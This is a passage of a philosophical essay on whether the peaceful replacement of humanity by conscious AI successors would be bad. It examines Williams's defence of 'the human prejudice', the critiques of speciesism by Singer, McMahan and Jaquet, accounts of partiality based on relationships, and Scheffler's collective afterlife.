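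In one of Williams's imagined cases, alien visitors are kind but revolting, with what seem to be worms crawling all over their faces, and they would like to live close to us. We can never get used to them, even though a philosopher might point out that kindness matters morally and ugliness doesn't. They also want, in their gentle way, to make the rest of the world more disgusting by our standards. Williams doesn't say what we should do. He later suggests that two species might agree about morality and still be too different to live together, in which case they could keep their distance and promise not to attack each other.

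The next visitors are quite good-looking, as well as kind and reasonable. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble. They therefore propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join the visitors on principle, even if we had some chance of resisting.

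Williams expects humanity to split into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters campaigning under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compares the resisters to Basque separatists, who appeal to loyalty to their own people. Neither "Basque" nor "human being" is a moral term, but loyalty to one's group is a moral idea that everybody understands, whether or not they approve of it. Williams thinks we already use this idea whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We never have to spell it out, because no other species can appeal to a loyalty of its own. He doesn't claim that such loyalties are always good, and mentions the lies and violence that often go with them.

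The collaborators need arguments that both humans and aliens can accept. Many philosophers think that any rational being could accept the true principles of morality. Williams points out that such principles may not protect our peculiarities. If the managers are right that tolerating our prejudices leads to injustice, then those principles imply that the prejudices should be eliminated.

Williams then supposes that the aliens are fair-minded and far-sighted, know our history well, and conclude that we will never lose our prejudices, so that things can't improve in this part of the universe until we have been removed. He doesn't say that wise aliens would think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he asks how collaborators who hesitated could be sure that they weren't giving in to one more selfish prejudice. He thinks that people who try to rise above every merely human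 way of seeing things may end up in this position, and that the only question left to ask them is "Which side are you on?"

Singer replies, in a passage that Grau quotes, that it is fantastic to suppose that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it were, he says, we should resist the instinct to back our own tribe and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." This is a consistent position, and a braver one than most people would take. It also supports replacement less than it seems to, because Singer would accept our removal only if there were no other way to prevent something much worse. In a fair comparison, the humans are flourishing and do no great harm, so his judge would have no grounds to remove them.

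Savulescu thinks we could resist, but he justifies it by self-interest. A soldier may have a moral duty to die for his country and still have most reason to desert, and we might be in the same position with the aliens. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether someone who believes in universal principles could justify resistance morally. Savulescu says only that we could resist by setting morality aside. Grau also thinks Savulescu passes too quickly over the managers, treating them as if they would remove only our bias towards our own species, when in Williams's story they would also remove parts of our culture.

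Elsewhere in the same essay, Savulescu comes close to endorsing replacement, saying that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior beings "rather than continue the human line". Williams meant his story to show where a certain way of thinking could lead. Seven years later, Shiller used a different argument to recommend that outcome.

Grau doubts that further argument will settle the matter. Singer thinks we should have the courage to accept conclusions that Williams regards as fatal objections to a theory, and Grau attributes this to a basic difference in how much authority people give to moral theory. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also takes Williams's side against Savulescu. Patrone contrasts writers on biotechnology who ask only about rights, duties, benefits and harms with others who also ask what it means to be human. She concludes only that there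 is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

### Misreadings, and a question about weight

Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher who wrote his doctorate under Williams, was a vegetarian and knew that Williams had little respect for vegetarians. For years he assumed that Williams must have good arguments for eating meat, and after Williams died he read the lecture to find out what they were. In *Bernard Williams*, an affectionate memoir, McMahan calls the lecture "a profound disappointment".

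Cora Diamond (2018) thinks that critics such as Singer and McMahan have misunderstood the lecture. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, she reads it together with Williams's other work, including his attacks on the ambition to build a general theory of morality. Readers who expect a theory will look for a principle that tells them what humans may do to other creatures, and Williams doesn't offer one. On animals, at least, the text suggests that McMahan was looking for the wrong thing. Williams says that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways in which we treat animals and that he disagrees with their reasons, which suggests that he wasn't defending factory farming.

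McMahan makes two other points, which don't depend on what Williams thought about meat. The first is that a special relationship gives us stronger reasons to help someone but doesn't weaken our reasons not to harm anyone else. A father has more reason to feed his own child than a stranger's, but being a father doesn't weaken his reasons not to kill the stranger's child. This does little to weaken the case against peaceful replacement, because a woman who wants humanity to continue, and has children partly for that reason, isn't harming any machine. It would be different if conscious machines already existed and she wanted to switch them off to make room for more people.

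McMahan's other point is harder to answer. Some relationships justify much more partiality than others. Being someone's parent justifies a lot, while McMahan thinks that being a fellow citizen gives a person hardly any extra reason to help one stranger rather than another. He complains that Williams never asks how much partiality belonging to the same species justifies. McMahan himself thinks it justifies very little, much like belonging to the same race. Williams's supporters can dispute that, but they can't quote him against it, because he doesn't say how strong the loyalty is. Grau doesn't say either. He argues that being human can matter morally, leaves open when and how much, and allows that a non-human animal could sometimes have a moral status as high as a human's, or higher.

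### From visitors to successors

Williams does show that an opponent of replacement gives a moral reason when she says that she wants humanity to continue because it is her own kind. Other people can understand this reason, and many share it. She doesn't have to show that humans are cleverer or happier than the machines, or that humanity has cosmic importance. If a successionist tells her that consciousness is what matters, she can ask him why it matters, and his answer may be no deeper than hers.

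But a reason can be intelligible without being strong. Someone who supports his local football team has an intelligible reason to hope it wins, though nobody thinks a defeat is a catastrophe. Loyalty to humanity is surely more serious, but Williams doesn't say how much more. Two people could accept everything in his lecture and still disagree about replacement, with one thinking it slightly worse than a human future and the other thinking it almost as bad as an empty world.

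Williams doesn't rank futures without humans. The closest he comes is quoting a fable from Nietzsche in which some clever animals on a remote planet invent knowledge and then die out, and it is as though nothing had happened. The fable describes a world with no one left in it, but after replacement there would still be minds with their own point of view, and they might think that a great deal had happened. They might study human history, and some might be sorry that we had gone.

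His stories also differ from peaceful replacement because in all the difficult ones outsiders want to change our world, change us or get rid of us. The case of the far-sighted judges is weak evidence about loyalty, since people would fight for their lives whether or not they cared about their species. The managers are a better test because they don't kill anyone. If we still object to what they are doing, we must be objecting to the loss of something human, or to their imposing it on us. Williams's story doesn't separate these objections, and only the first would apply to a species that died out willingly.

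Williams's own comparison with the Basques can be extended to this case. Suppose nobody had ever oppressed the Basques, but over a century Basque parents freely chose to raise their children in Spanish or French, until the last speaker of Basque died. A loyal Basque could reasonably grieve, but he would have no enemy to resist, and it would be strange to ask the parents "Which side are you on?" when they were Basques themselves. Someone loyal to humanity would be in the same position if people freely chose to have no more children. He might not even know how to be loyal, since he could stand by the species or by its members' decision.

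Conscious successors could also dispute what humans decide about them. Williams says that anyone who thought the arrival of intelligent aliens raised only the question of how we should treat them would have badly underestimated the problem. The same is true of machines with opinions about their own future. People couldn't act as trustees for such machines, as they do for other animals, and decide how much of the world the machines should have. The machines could also appeal to a loyalty of their own. If "they're one of us" is a good reason when a human gives it, it is hard to see why it would be a worse one when a machine does.

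## Whether species loyalty is arbitrary

Racists also give "they're one of us" as a reason, and we don't accept it when they use it to turn away a qualified job applicant. Anyone who would mourn humanity because it is her own kind therefore has to explain why her reason is better than theirs. Williams showed that other people can understand loyalty to humanity, but that doesn't distinguish it from loyalty to a race, which they can also understand.

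The comparison is as old as the word "speciesism". According to Hopster (2022), in *Science and Speciesism*, the psychologist Richard Ryder thought of the word in his bath near Oxford in 1970, and put it in a leaflet that he circulated around the city. In an essay the following year, Ryder wrote that "race" and "species" are both vague terms that sort living creatures largely by physical appearance, and that discrimination on either ground is illogical in the same way. Singer took up the word and combined it with the principle that similar interests deserve equal consideration. The resulting charge against species loyalty has four steps:

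1. We may count one being's interests for more than another's similar interests only if there is a morally relevant difference between the two beings.
2. Belonging to a species is a biological fact about which creatures one can breed with, or what one's chromosomes are like.
3. A biological fact of this kind is no more morally relevant than skin colour.
4. So someone who gives extra weight to humans just because they are human is being arbitrary, as a racist is.

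Savulescu puts the charge in roughly these terms, and Grau counts at least six places in his essay where he calls species membership arbitrary.

Some defenders of human priority, including the philosopher Carl Cohen in 1986, reply that species differ in ways that matter, while races don't. Hopster points out that Singer can accept these differences, because equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment. A dog has no use for a vote, so denying it one doesn't wrong it. Cohen's reply also doesn't help opponents of replacement, because flourishing AI successors would have friendships, long-term plans and opinions about how others should treat them. The differences between people and dogs therefore wouldn't separate people from successors. Opponents have to defend loyalty to humanity against beings who would have nearly every trait, other than being human, that people usually cite to explain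 why humans are special.

### How far the analogy with racism holds

Williams thought people defend their preference for humans differently from how racists defend racism. Racists, he said, either discriminate without stating a reason or look for further reasons, such as supposed differences in intelligence, which turn out to be rationalizations. People who favour humans do so openly, as when they campaign for human rights, and they don't usually feel that "it's a human being" needs any support.

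Savulescu answers that this difference is accidental. A racist could say "he's white" without giving a further reason, and someone who favours humans could offer a bad rationalization, such as that only humans have souls. Grau thinks this misses the point, since Williams was describing how these attitudes work in real life, and something can be a deep fact about us even if it might have been otherwise. But Grau also notes that Williams didn't claim to have shown that the preference for humans isn't a prejudice.

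Savulescu is right on the point that matters here. The way people defend a preference shows how basic it is to their thinking, but not whether it is justified. A landlord who turns away black tenants, for example, is no better if he doesn't cite pseudoscience to defend doing so.

The difference Williams noticed might also disappear once conscious machines existed. As Williams said, animals can't answer back, so people have never had to justify favouring humans to anyone who wasn't human. If machines asked why their interests counted for less, "you aren't human" might begin to sound like something a segregationist would say, and people might well start looking for rationalizations to support it.

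*Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* argues that the analogy with racism fails for another reason. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had replied to Singer that a person who favours humans because of a moral intuition isn't prejudiced, provided she also trusts her intuitions on other moral questions. Racists, by contrast, rely on claims about intelligence or character that don't meet the standards of evidence they apply elsewhere. Many philosophers found Kagan's reply unsatisfactory, so the paper appeals to disagreement among experts.

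The paper defines epistemic peers on a question as people who are about equally good at reasoning about it, equally familiar with the evidence and equally sincere. It defines a prejudiced belief as one that is irrational, dismissive of evidence and ill-intentioned. More than twenty philosophers have defended some form of speciesism, including Williams, Diamond and Martha Nussbaum, and at least some of them are probably the peers of opponents such as Singer and McMahan. But if an opponent accepts that a speciesist is her peer, she can't consistently call him prejudiced, because she has already granted that he is as rational, well informed and sincere as she is.

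This argument works only if nobody can be prejudiced without having all three faults. That seems wrong, since an employer may sincerely want to be fair and still keep favoring applicants whose names sound like his own. The paper also doesn't claim that speciesism is true, and an expert can be sincere, well informed and mistaken. At most, the argument gives us a reason not to dismiss an opponent of replacement as a bigot. It doesn't settle whether she is right, and the experts the paper cites were mostly disagreeing about animals.

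### The everyday concept of a human being

Grau himself rejects the claim that being human is just a biological fact. Following Diamond and the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he says that the concept of a human being we use in ethics differs from the one biologists use. People had the idea of a human being long before anyone knew about chromosomes. The ethical concept is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Grau quotes Gaita as saying that a genetic code settles whether something is *Homo sapiens*, whatever it looks like, but that our idea of humankind grew out of the ways we respond to one another and depends little on the code. Sophie-Grace Chappell, another philosopher whom Grau quotes, says more plainly that it is common sense to group together creatures that share a genetic heritage, a physiology and a way of behaving. Chappell uses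 "species" to mean only such a group.

Grau supports this with examples of how people treat one another. One is Diamond's point that we don't eat our dead. Another, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is that a child has a right to learn a language but a chimpanzee does not, even if it is clever enough to learn one. McMahan admits that if only an individual's own characteristics matter, it is difficult to justify treating dead humans and dead animals differently. But he asks whether this is a problem for that view or for our practices.

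Two thought experiments by the philosopher Travis Timmerman, retold in Jaquet's *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), show how loosely the everyday concept of a human fits biology. Anomaly has human parents and looks like any other baby, but a mutation means she could never have children with a human, and she will never be smarter than an average dog. Irene has human DNA and mental capacities similar to Anomaly's, but a scientist has given her chemicals that make her look exactly like a dog. If genes define our species, Anomaly isn't human, and if physical form defines it, Irene isn't. Timmerman expects that people who think all humans have a higher moral status will give up this view once they see that it denies that status to one of the two.

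Jaquet thinks speciesism is wrong, but he disagrees with Timmerman's prediction. He expects most people to say that Anomaly and Irene are obviously both human, and that the scientific definitions don't capture what they mean by "human". He also doubts they need a better definition, since someone could reasonably go on believing that free will matters morally even if every existing definition of it had failed.

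Another of Savulescu's thought experiments is closer to the case of AI successors. Suppose we discovered that half of all humans, perhaps including people we know well, were based on silicon rather than carbon. Savulescu thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't be bothered, but he thinks that's because we would still regard the silicon people as human. If so, the case shows only that we don't care about the biologist's concept of a human. Chappell, discussing a similar case, prefers to say that we would have accepted a second species as persons. Grau doubts that much depends on which description we choose.

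The choice between Grau's description and Chappell's matters a great deal for replacement. Suppose the carbon people gradually stopped having children while the silicon people carried on, with the same languages, disputes and football clubs. No member of *Homo sapiens* would be left, so this would count as replacement in the sense used here, yet few people would call it a catastrophe. If Grau's description is right, that is because humanity would have survived. Someone who objects to replacement could then still say that humanity would be lost if quite different machines took over. If Chappell's is right, humanity would have ended, but we wouldn't mind much as long as people like us were still around. The objector would then have to wonder whether she was ever loyal to humanity at all. Either way, she can't rest her objection on biology. She has to say what the silicon people share with us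 that AI successors would lack, which may depend on whether successors could count as human themselves.

The everyday concept therefore answers the complaint that loyalty to humanity is loyalty to a set of chromosomes. It doesn't fully answer the charge of arbitrariness, because racists have thick concepts too. In the segregated American South, "white" meant much more than a skin colour. It brought to mind certain churches, schools, manners and a version of history, and many people built their lives around it. It was still a bad concept, largely because it relied on the belief that black people were inferior. Loyalty to humanity doesn't need such a belief. A woman can sit up all night with a dying stranger because he is a fellow human, without thinking that a conscious machine would deserve less.

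### Whether relationships can justify it

Perhaps a special relationship among human beings justifies their loyalty to one another. Pugh and colleagues start from a familiar kind of case, in which two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother is drowning on the other. Normally you should save two people rather than one, but most of us think you may save your brother. You may not choose the one over the two because he is a man or white, though. A theory of partiality has to explain why being someone's brother is different.

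Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher John Cottingham's view that a partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Friendship clearly does, and the evidence suggests that people flourish more in societies without racial favouritism. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on how the evidence turns out. If people flourished more with racial favouritism, Cottingham would have to allow it.

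Niko Kolodny's *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010) offers an answer that looks more promising. According to the philosopher Nina Brewer-Davis, Kolodny explains the difference by shared history. Old friends have years of favours, holidays and arguments behind them, whereas two people who merely have the same skin colour may never have met. Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny doesn't explain why shared history matters, and so can't defend his claims about which relationships call for partiality. She thinks it matters because people who share a history influence each other, including each other's beliefs.

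But if partiality depends on personal history of this kind, it rules out partiality toward most of humanity as well as toward one's race. You have no history with a farmer in Peru whom you will never meet. You can't have one with a woman born in 2300 either, because you might influence her but she can't influence you. You also have no personal history with the human species itself, since it isn't a person.

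Pugh and colleagues avoid this problem by appealing to the history of the whole species. Over many thousands of years, our ancestors developed the abilities that distinguish people from other animals and used them to build cultures. Only humans share this part of our history, though we share earlier biological history with chimpanzees. The Peruvian farmer shares it, and the woman born in 2300 will inherit it, so the account covers strangers and future people.

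Smaller groups, however, also have shared histories. Pugh and colleagues mention that the philosopher Thomas Hurka has defended partiality towards one's nation on the basis of shared history. A racial group can have a shared history too. Some of these loyalties seem harmless. For example, few people would object if members of a persecuted minority looked after one another. But if shared history can support both good and bad loyalties, we need another way to judge which kind loyalty to humanity is.

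If these accounts require a personal history, they rule out favouring one's race, but they also rule out favouring most human beings. Letting a group's history count would include all human beings, but then the accounts would no longer rule out favouring one's race. Pugh and colleagues call their account a sketch and report that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler both doubt whether this approach can justify partiality to humanity. They accept that if their account fails, such partiality may be no better than racism.

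In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends moral individualism, roughly the view that how we should treat an individual depends on that individual's own characteristics and not on the group they belong to. He discusses several arguments for giving all humans a higher status than any animal. One is that human beings by nature have advanced mental capacities, even though some individuals lack them. Others appeal to a form of life that all humans share and no animal can fully join. McMahan concludes that none of these arguments gives us a reason to treat animals worse than humans whose mental capacities are no higher than theirs.

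Successors would be in a very different position from animals because nobody doubts their capacities. If it is in their nature to reason and make plans, an argument from the nature of their kind gives them the same status as us. The appeal to a shared form of life might exclude some successors, particularly if they lived in ways we could barely understand. But it would be odd if their happiness mattered less because they had no childhoods or family dinners. McMahan's individualism allows special relationships to be a separate source of reasons, though he gives shared species membership very little weight as such a relationship.

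Some philosophers think the relationship matters more. Thomas Scanlon, in a passage quoted by *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, says that the mere fact that a being is "of human born" gives us a strong reason to treat it as we treat other humans. He denies that this is a prejudice, because the reason comes from our own relation to such beings. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, also thinks that McMahan dismisses species membership too quickly. But Scanlon's reason supports including every human being, such as a baby with a severe mental disability, without supporting the exclusion of a conscious machine. Kumar is concerned with when killing is permissible, and the comparison we are considering involves no killing.

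Accounts based on relationships also have trouble justifying partiality toward the species as a whole. They explain why you may do more for one person than for another when both exist or will exist, but not why there should be more people of the favoured kind. If you love your brother, you have a special reason to pull him out of the water, but no special reason to wish that your parents had had another son. Similarly, loyalty to every human being who ever lives is compatible with no more being born after a certain date, and a person has fulfilled it if the last generation grows old in comfort.

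*Justifying Partiality* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of justification for partiality: those based on relationships, those based on a person's most important projects, and those based on the people or things themselves. A project can easily extend to people one will never meet. For example, a woman who has spent thirty years helping to revive Cornish has a reason to want people to be speaking it in 2300. Someone could care about humanity's survival in the same way, which would give her a reason to be partial to the species, not just its present members. But a project gives this kind of reason only to people who have taken it up, and a successionist who has devoted his career to building worthy successors has a project too.

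### The argument from tribalism

All these accounts try to justify a belief that people already have. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet thinks that we should distrust the belief because of where it comes from. He compares it to the belief of Pam, who comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms known to make people hallucinate marsupials. There might be a kangaroo there, but she no longer has a good reason to think so. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It needs evidence that a belief comes from a certain process and that the process is unreliable.

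Jaquet's proposed process is tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. He cites a 1973 experiment in which participants knew they had been grouped at random, yet still tended to accept less money for their own group to stay ahead of the other. He argues that we treat animals as another such group. For instance, British participants in a word-matching task paired animal words with French names more often than with English ones. People also tend to be kinder to animals that resemble us, as we would expect if they were judging how close each animal was to their own group.

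Jaquet gives two reasons to think tribalism is unreliable on moral questions. First, it evolved because it helped people cooperate in societies of a few thousand, which has nothing to do with whether the moral beliefs it produces are true. Second, it has produced many false beliefs, including racist ones. In one study he mentions, job applicants with typically white names received 50 per cent more interview invitations than equally good applicants with black-sounding names, and employers who advertised equal opportunities were no fairer than the rest. People who accept speciesist claims are also more likely to accept racist and sexist ones.

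As with the kangaroo, this doesn't prove that the belief is false. But Jaquet thinks that once we set aside the intuition that humans matter more, our other intuitions count against speciesism. One of them is that it would be wrong to treat peaceful, intelligent aliens as we treat animals. This intuition is particularly relevant to AI successors, who would be much more like the aliens than like animals. He also warns that tribal feelings get stronger when people think about the boundary between the groups. Debates about replacement constantly set "us" against "them", so they may make people especially prone to this bias.

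One objection is that evolution also shaped our feelings about our families, so if an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to humanity, it seems to discredit a mother's belief that she should put her son first. Jaquet replies that family loyalty comes from a different mechanism, which favours relatives, and that friendship depends on reciprocity. But these mechanisms evolved too, and he accepts that beliefs about special duties to family and friends might therefore be unjustified. Someone who is surer that parents may favour their children than of any theory about evolution and moral truth can reasonably reject this part of his argument. She would still have to answer the evidence that tribalism leads people to racist beliefs.

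The best reply is that someone can be loyal to humanity without believing the claim Jaquet wants to debunk, that humans matter more than other animals or have a higher moral status. Williams claimed only that humans matter more to us. A father who learns that natural selection explains his love for his daughter hasn't discovered a mistake, because he never thought she was more important than other children from a neutral point of view. The same can be true of someone who loves humanity.

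This reply has a limit, because the belief that we may act on such a love is still a moral belief, and tribalism could have produced it too. A white man who said only that white people mattered more to him wouldn't be making a false claim about their status, but we would still think he shouldn't hire on that basis. So an opponent of replacement should check how much of her dismay comes from rivalry. She could imagine that the successors live in a distant galaxy and never have anything to do with us, while humanity dies out peacefully for unrelated reasons. If she minds this much less than the successors inheriting the Earth, she was probably reacting in part to another group's success. If she minds it just as much, tribal rivalry is a less likely explanation.

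### When successors favour their own kind

Centuries after the last human has died, a community of conscious machines might have room for one new settlement. They could use it to bring back humans from stored DNA or to raise more young machines, and they might choose the machines because those are their own young. If humans may favour humans, it is hard to say what the machines would have done wrong.

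If AI successors were equally loyal to their own kind, that would not show that loyalty to humanity is mistaken, just as the neighbours' love for their children does not show that a mother is wrong to love hers. Loyalty to humanity would be inconsistent only if humans claimed a permission to favour their own kind that they denied to everyone else.

Loyalty to humanity can be consistent if it allows every species to favour its own, but consistency doesn't show that it isn't arbitrary. A racial separatist can also say that every race may favour its own, and we don't think better of his view because he applies it evenly. Whether loyalty to humanity is arbitrary depends on whether something in human life deserves loyalty, and whether people can value it without believing anything false or hateful about others.

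Imagining how machines loyal to their own kind might treat us helps show what kind of loyalty we could accept. Most people wouldn't blame a machine for spending its free time with its own offspring instead of teaching human children, but they would object if machine surgeons operated on humans without anaesthetic because the pain was only human. So if we want successors to take our suffering seriously, however loyal they are to one another, we have to take theirs seriously too. An opponent of replacement can accept this, because she doesn't need to think the successors' lives are worth less than ours.

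She does have to accept that her reason is agent-relative. It may justify her grieving for humanity and hoping it survives, but it gives the successors no reason to wish humans had continued in their place. A successor who found her diary might understand her grief and still be glad that things turned out as they did.

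## Scheffler's collective afterlife, with successors added

Much of what a person does each day may be worth doing only if there will be people after her. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends a view of this kind, and if he is right, she has a reason to hope that humanity outlives her even if she has never felt any loyalty to her species. In *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures delivered at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) uses "the collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other human beings after one's own death. He doesn't believe that anyone personally survives death, but he thinks we depend on the collective afterlife far more than we notice. His main argument compares the future we expect with one that has nobody in it, so we can't yet infer from it how we would feel about a future full of flourishing machines.

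### Doomsday and infertility

Scheffler first asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects most people to react with deep dismay. Few would be indifferent just because they won't be there to see it, which suggests that we care about more than our own experiences. He thinks we also care about more than the overall balance of good and bad, because few would try to work out whether the end of all torture and misery makes up for the end of all love and friendship. We would mind losing particular institutions and ways of life, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last.

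The news would also change what seemed worth doing. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its benefits would go to people who aren't born yet, so a scientist who knew about the asteroid might well give up. Without that news, she keeps working even though she knows she may die before anyone finds a cure.

In the doomsday case, the asteroid kills everyone you love who is still alive a month after your death, and that alone would horrify you. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no human has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this infertility case, so any dismay we still feel can't be about the early deaths of people we love. James's characters become listless and depressed. They lose interest even in sex, and the government opens "national porn shops" to revive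 it.

Scheffler doesn't insist on all of James's details. He relies on what he calls the afterlife conjecture, a prediction about what would happen to people in an infertile world:

- They would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities.
- They would no longer see reason to engage in many familiar pursuits.
- They would become emotionally detached from many of those activities and pursuits.

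The conjecture covers many activities, but not all. Scheffler thinks that people in severe pain would still want it to stop, and that friendship would probably stay important. Someone playing Monopoly could still want a hotel on her property, since the hotel never mattered outside the game.

The conjecture is about how people would feel, but Scheffler thinks it also shows what we already believe. Suppose a powerful being offered either to restore the human future or to give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. Either would cheer people up, but they would think that only the first made their work worthwhile. So they must believe that the value of their work depends on humanity actually having a future. Scheffler allows that they could be wrong. He finds it implausible that a cancer researcher who gave up would be making a mistake, but he is less certain about a historian who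 lost faith in his study of Bulgarian military history.

### Why strangers might matter more than we do

Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and we don't regard that as a catastrophe. In the infertile world, people would die at the same ages as they do now, and the only difference would be that no one new was born. Yet we would regard that as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival, or even the survival of those we love. He means that we can find life worthwhile while knowing that we will die, but couldn't do so nearly as well if we knew that humanity was about to end. He doesn't mean that we are secretly altruists who work harder for future strangers than for ourselves.

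There may be simpler explanations for this difference. Perhaps people in the infertile world are just disappointed, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have gained much confidence in their activities. Or perhaps people in the infertile world are afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler imagines giving them well-programmed robot carers, and cannot believe that they would then face the end of humanity as calmly as we face our own deaths.

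The philosopher Mark Johnston raises a better objection in Boston Review. He argues that we have learned to love people as mortals, so we are partly prepared for the loss when someone dies at ninety. We don't think of the human species as having a normal lifespan, so its end would shock us more, even if we cared less about the species than about the people we love. He adds that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more to us than those things do. For example, nothing would matter to us if the Big Bang hadn't happened, but we don't care about it more than we care about our children.

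Scheffler had considered a similar objection about oxygen. He answered that the human future also matters to us in its own right, and that losing it would give us a reason to abandon our projects, whereas a lack of oxygen would merely stop us. This reply is fair but leaves open how much the human future matters in its own right. Johnston tries to measure this by imagining that everyone he knows belongs to an infertile tribe that makes up half of humanity. Either the tribe dies now and the other half carries on for about seven generations, or the tribe's members live out their natural lives and humanity ends sooner. He says he doesn't know which he would choose.

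### Whether the last people should despair

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt replied to Scheffler in *Death and the Afterlife*, the 2013 book that grew out of the lectures. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf accepts that news of humanity's approaching end would be unsettling at first, but she sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other. She and Scheffler disagree about Alvy Singer, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his lifetime, while Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then.

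Frankfurt suspects that we want the species to continue largely because natural selection gave us that desire. He and Wolf also doubt that Scheffler has found a limit to our selfishness. If the end of humanity would ruin my life, I have a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen. As Johnston reports, Scheffler answered that little depends on the word "egoism". The surprising fact, if it is one, is that the fate of people we don't know can ruin our lives.

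Wolf's objection is more damaging, because if the last people could live well, the conjecture would give us much less reason to call their situation a catastrophe. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, supports her with the example of Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that everyone has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to value her work less, since the same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much and it was always going to melt by morning. He adds that most jobs serve people who already exist, and that the effort we now put into the distant future could go to fighting extreme poverty, where one donor can save hundreds of lives. People in the infertile world could therefore have lives as good as they had expected, although he accepts that they would have fewer people to help as the population shrank.

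Timmerman still thinks it would be right to lament the end of humanity, even if it made nobody's life worse overall. He compares this to a family who study art for years to prepare for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They have a better holiday without it, but they are right to be sorry. He thinks people in the infertile world have two reasons to lament. The world will contain far less good than they reasonably expected, and they will miss out on things they had built their lives around, such as having children.

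Flourishing successors would remove the impartial ground, because the world could then contain at least as much good as we expected. The personal ground would remain for a woman who had planned on having grandchildren, but it would weaken over time, since children who grew up knowing that they were the last would never have made such plans. And although the personal ground justifies her sorrow over her own plans, it doesn't show that the outcome is a catastrophe.

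Scheffler thinks our hope that humanity continues reveals that we care about more than experiences and good consequences, want to preserve what we value, and want a future we can feel connected to. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) argues that someone with none of these attitudes would have at least as strong a reason for the hope, since they could think that more time for human beings means more time for good experiences.

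Cholbi's argument makes the hope available to more people, but it doesn't help opponents of replacement. Someone who wants humanity to continue only because the future would then contain more good experiences should be just as pleased if machines have them. An opponent who relies on the collective afterlife needs the attitudes that Cholbi shows the hope doesn't require, especially the wish to preserve what we value and to feel connected to the future.

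Johnston also worries that Scheffler's view could turn human life into a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays early investors with money from later ones. Suppose that a life can be worthwhile only if worthwhile human lives come after it. Humanity will end one day, so the last generation's lives won't be worthwhile. Then neither will their parents' lives, and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston thinks this is absurd, because the joy of music or of a conversation with a friend is good whatever happens later.

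The worry is a good reason not to say that all value depends on the future, but Scheffler doesn't say that. He thinks we need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time after we die, not forever, though he admits he isn't sure we have a reason to draw the line there. And if the last people's friendships are worth something, as he allows, then so is the work of earlier people who made those friendships possible, and Johnston's regress never starts. Even if the regress were real, successors wouldn't solve it, because they too will come to an end and would only add more generations to it.

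### What Scheffler says about non-human heirs

In a long footnote to the lectures, Scheffler supposes that human beings are about to disappear but that a new species of non-human persons will suddenly emerge on Earth, and he asks whether this would restore our confidence in what we do. If it would, we may care about the survival of persons of any species, and if not, we may care about human beings in particular. Or we may care about people who share our values and will carry on our traditions. In that case, non-humans with our values might restore our confidence as well as humans would, but humans without those values would not restore it.

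Scheffler says this is partly an empirical question and extremely hard to answer. He thinks the new species might be some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as our own survival. We want human beings to survive, he says, even though we know their values will change in ways we wouldn't always welcome. He also doubts that the new species could give us "a personalized relation to the future".

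He means the feeling that we would still have a place in the world after our deaths. If people who love you will be alive to remember you, the future is like a party you had to leave early. Without them, it is more like a gathering of strangers. The species in the footnote would be strangers because it appears out of nowhere, but AI successors needn't be. A man might have worked beside one for thirty years and taught another to play the cello, and both might miss him when he died. So the one reason Scheffler gives for his doubt, which he presents as only part of the explanation, is much weaker for successors who have shared our lives.

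Other commentators also disagree about who would count as an heir. John Danaher, writing for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), thinks the collective afterlife could consist of human-like beings who aren't *Homo sapiens*, as long as they had goals and aspirations similar to ours, shared some of our values and weren't living in misery.

In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) writes that human survival may not be enough. He says it would look very much like doomsday if our culture died out completely and another human culture replaced it. He adds that learning that other people would eventually resettle the country would hardly console Americans facing a nuclear war. He has no such worry about cultures that gradually merge, because newcomers can use and build on what they find. He also borrows Simone de Beauvoir's idea that whatever we make is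 a "point of departure" that other people are free to take up or ignore. Beauvoir was thinking of human beings, but her idea would also seem to cover a machine that was free to develop someone's theory or improve their recipe.

### The infertile world with successors

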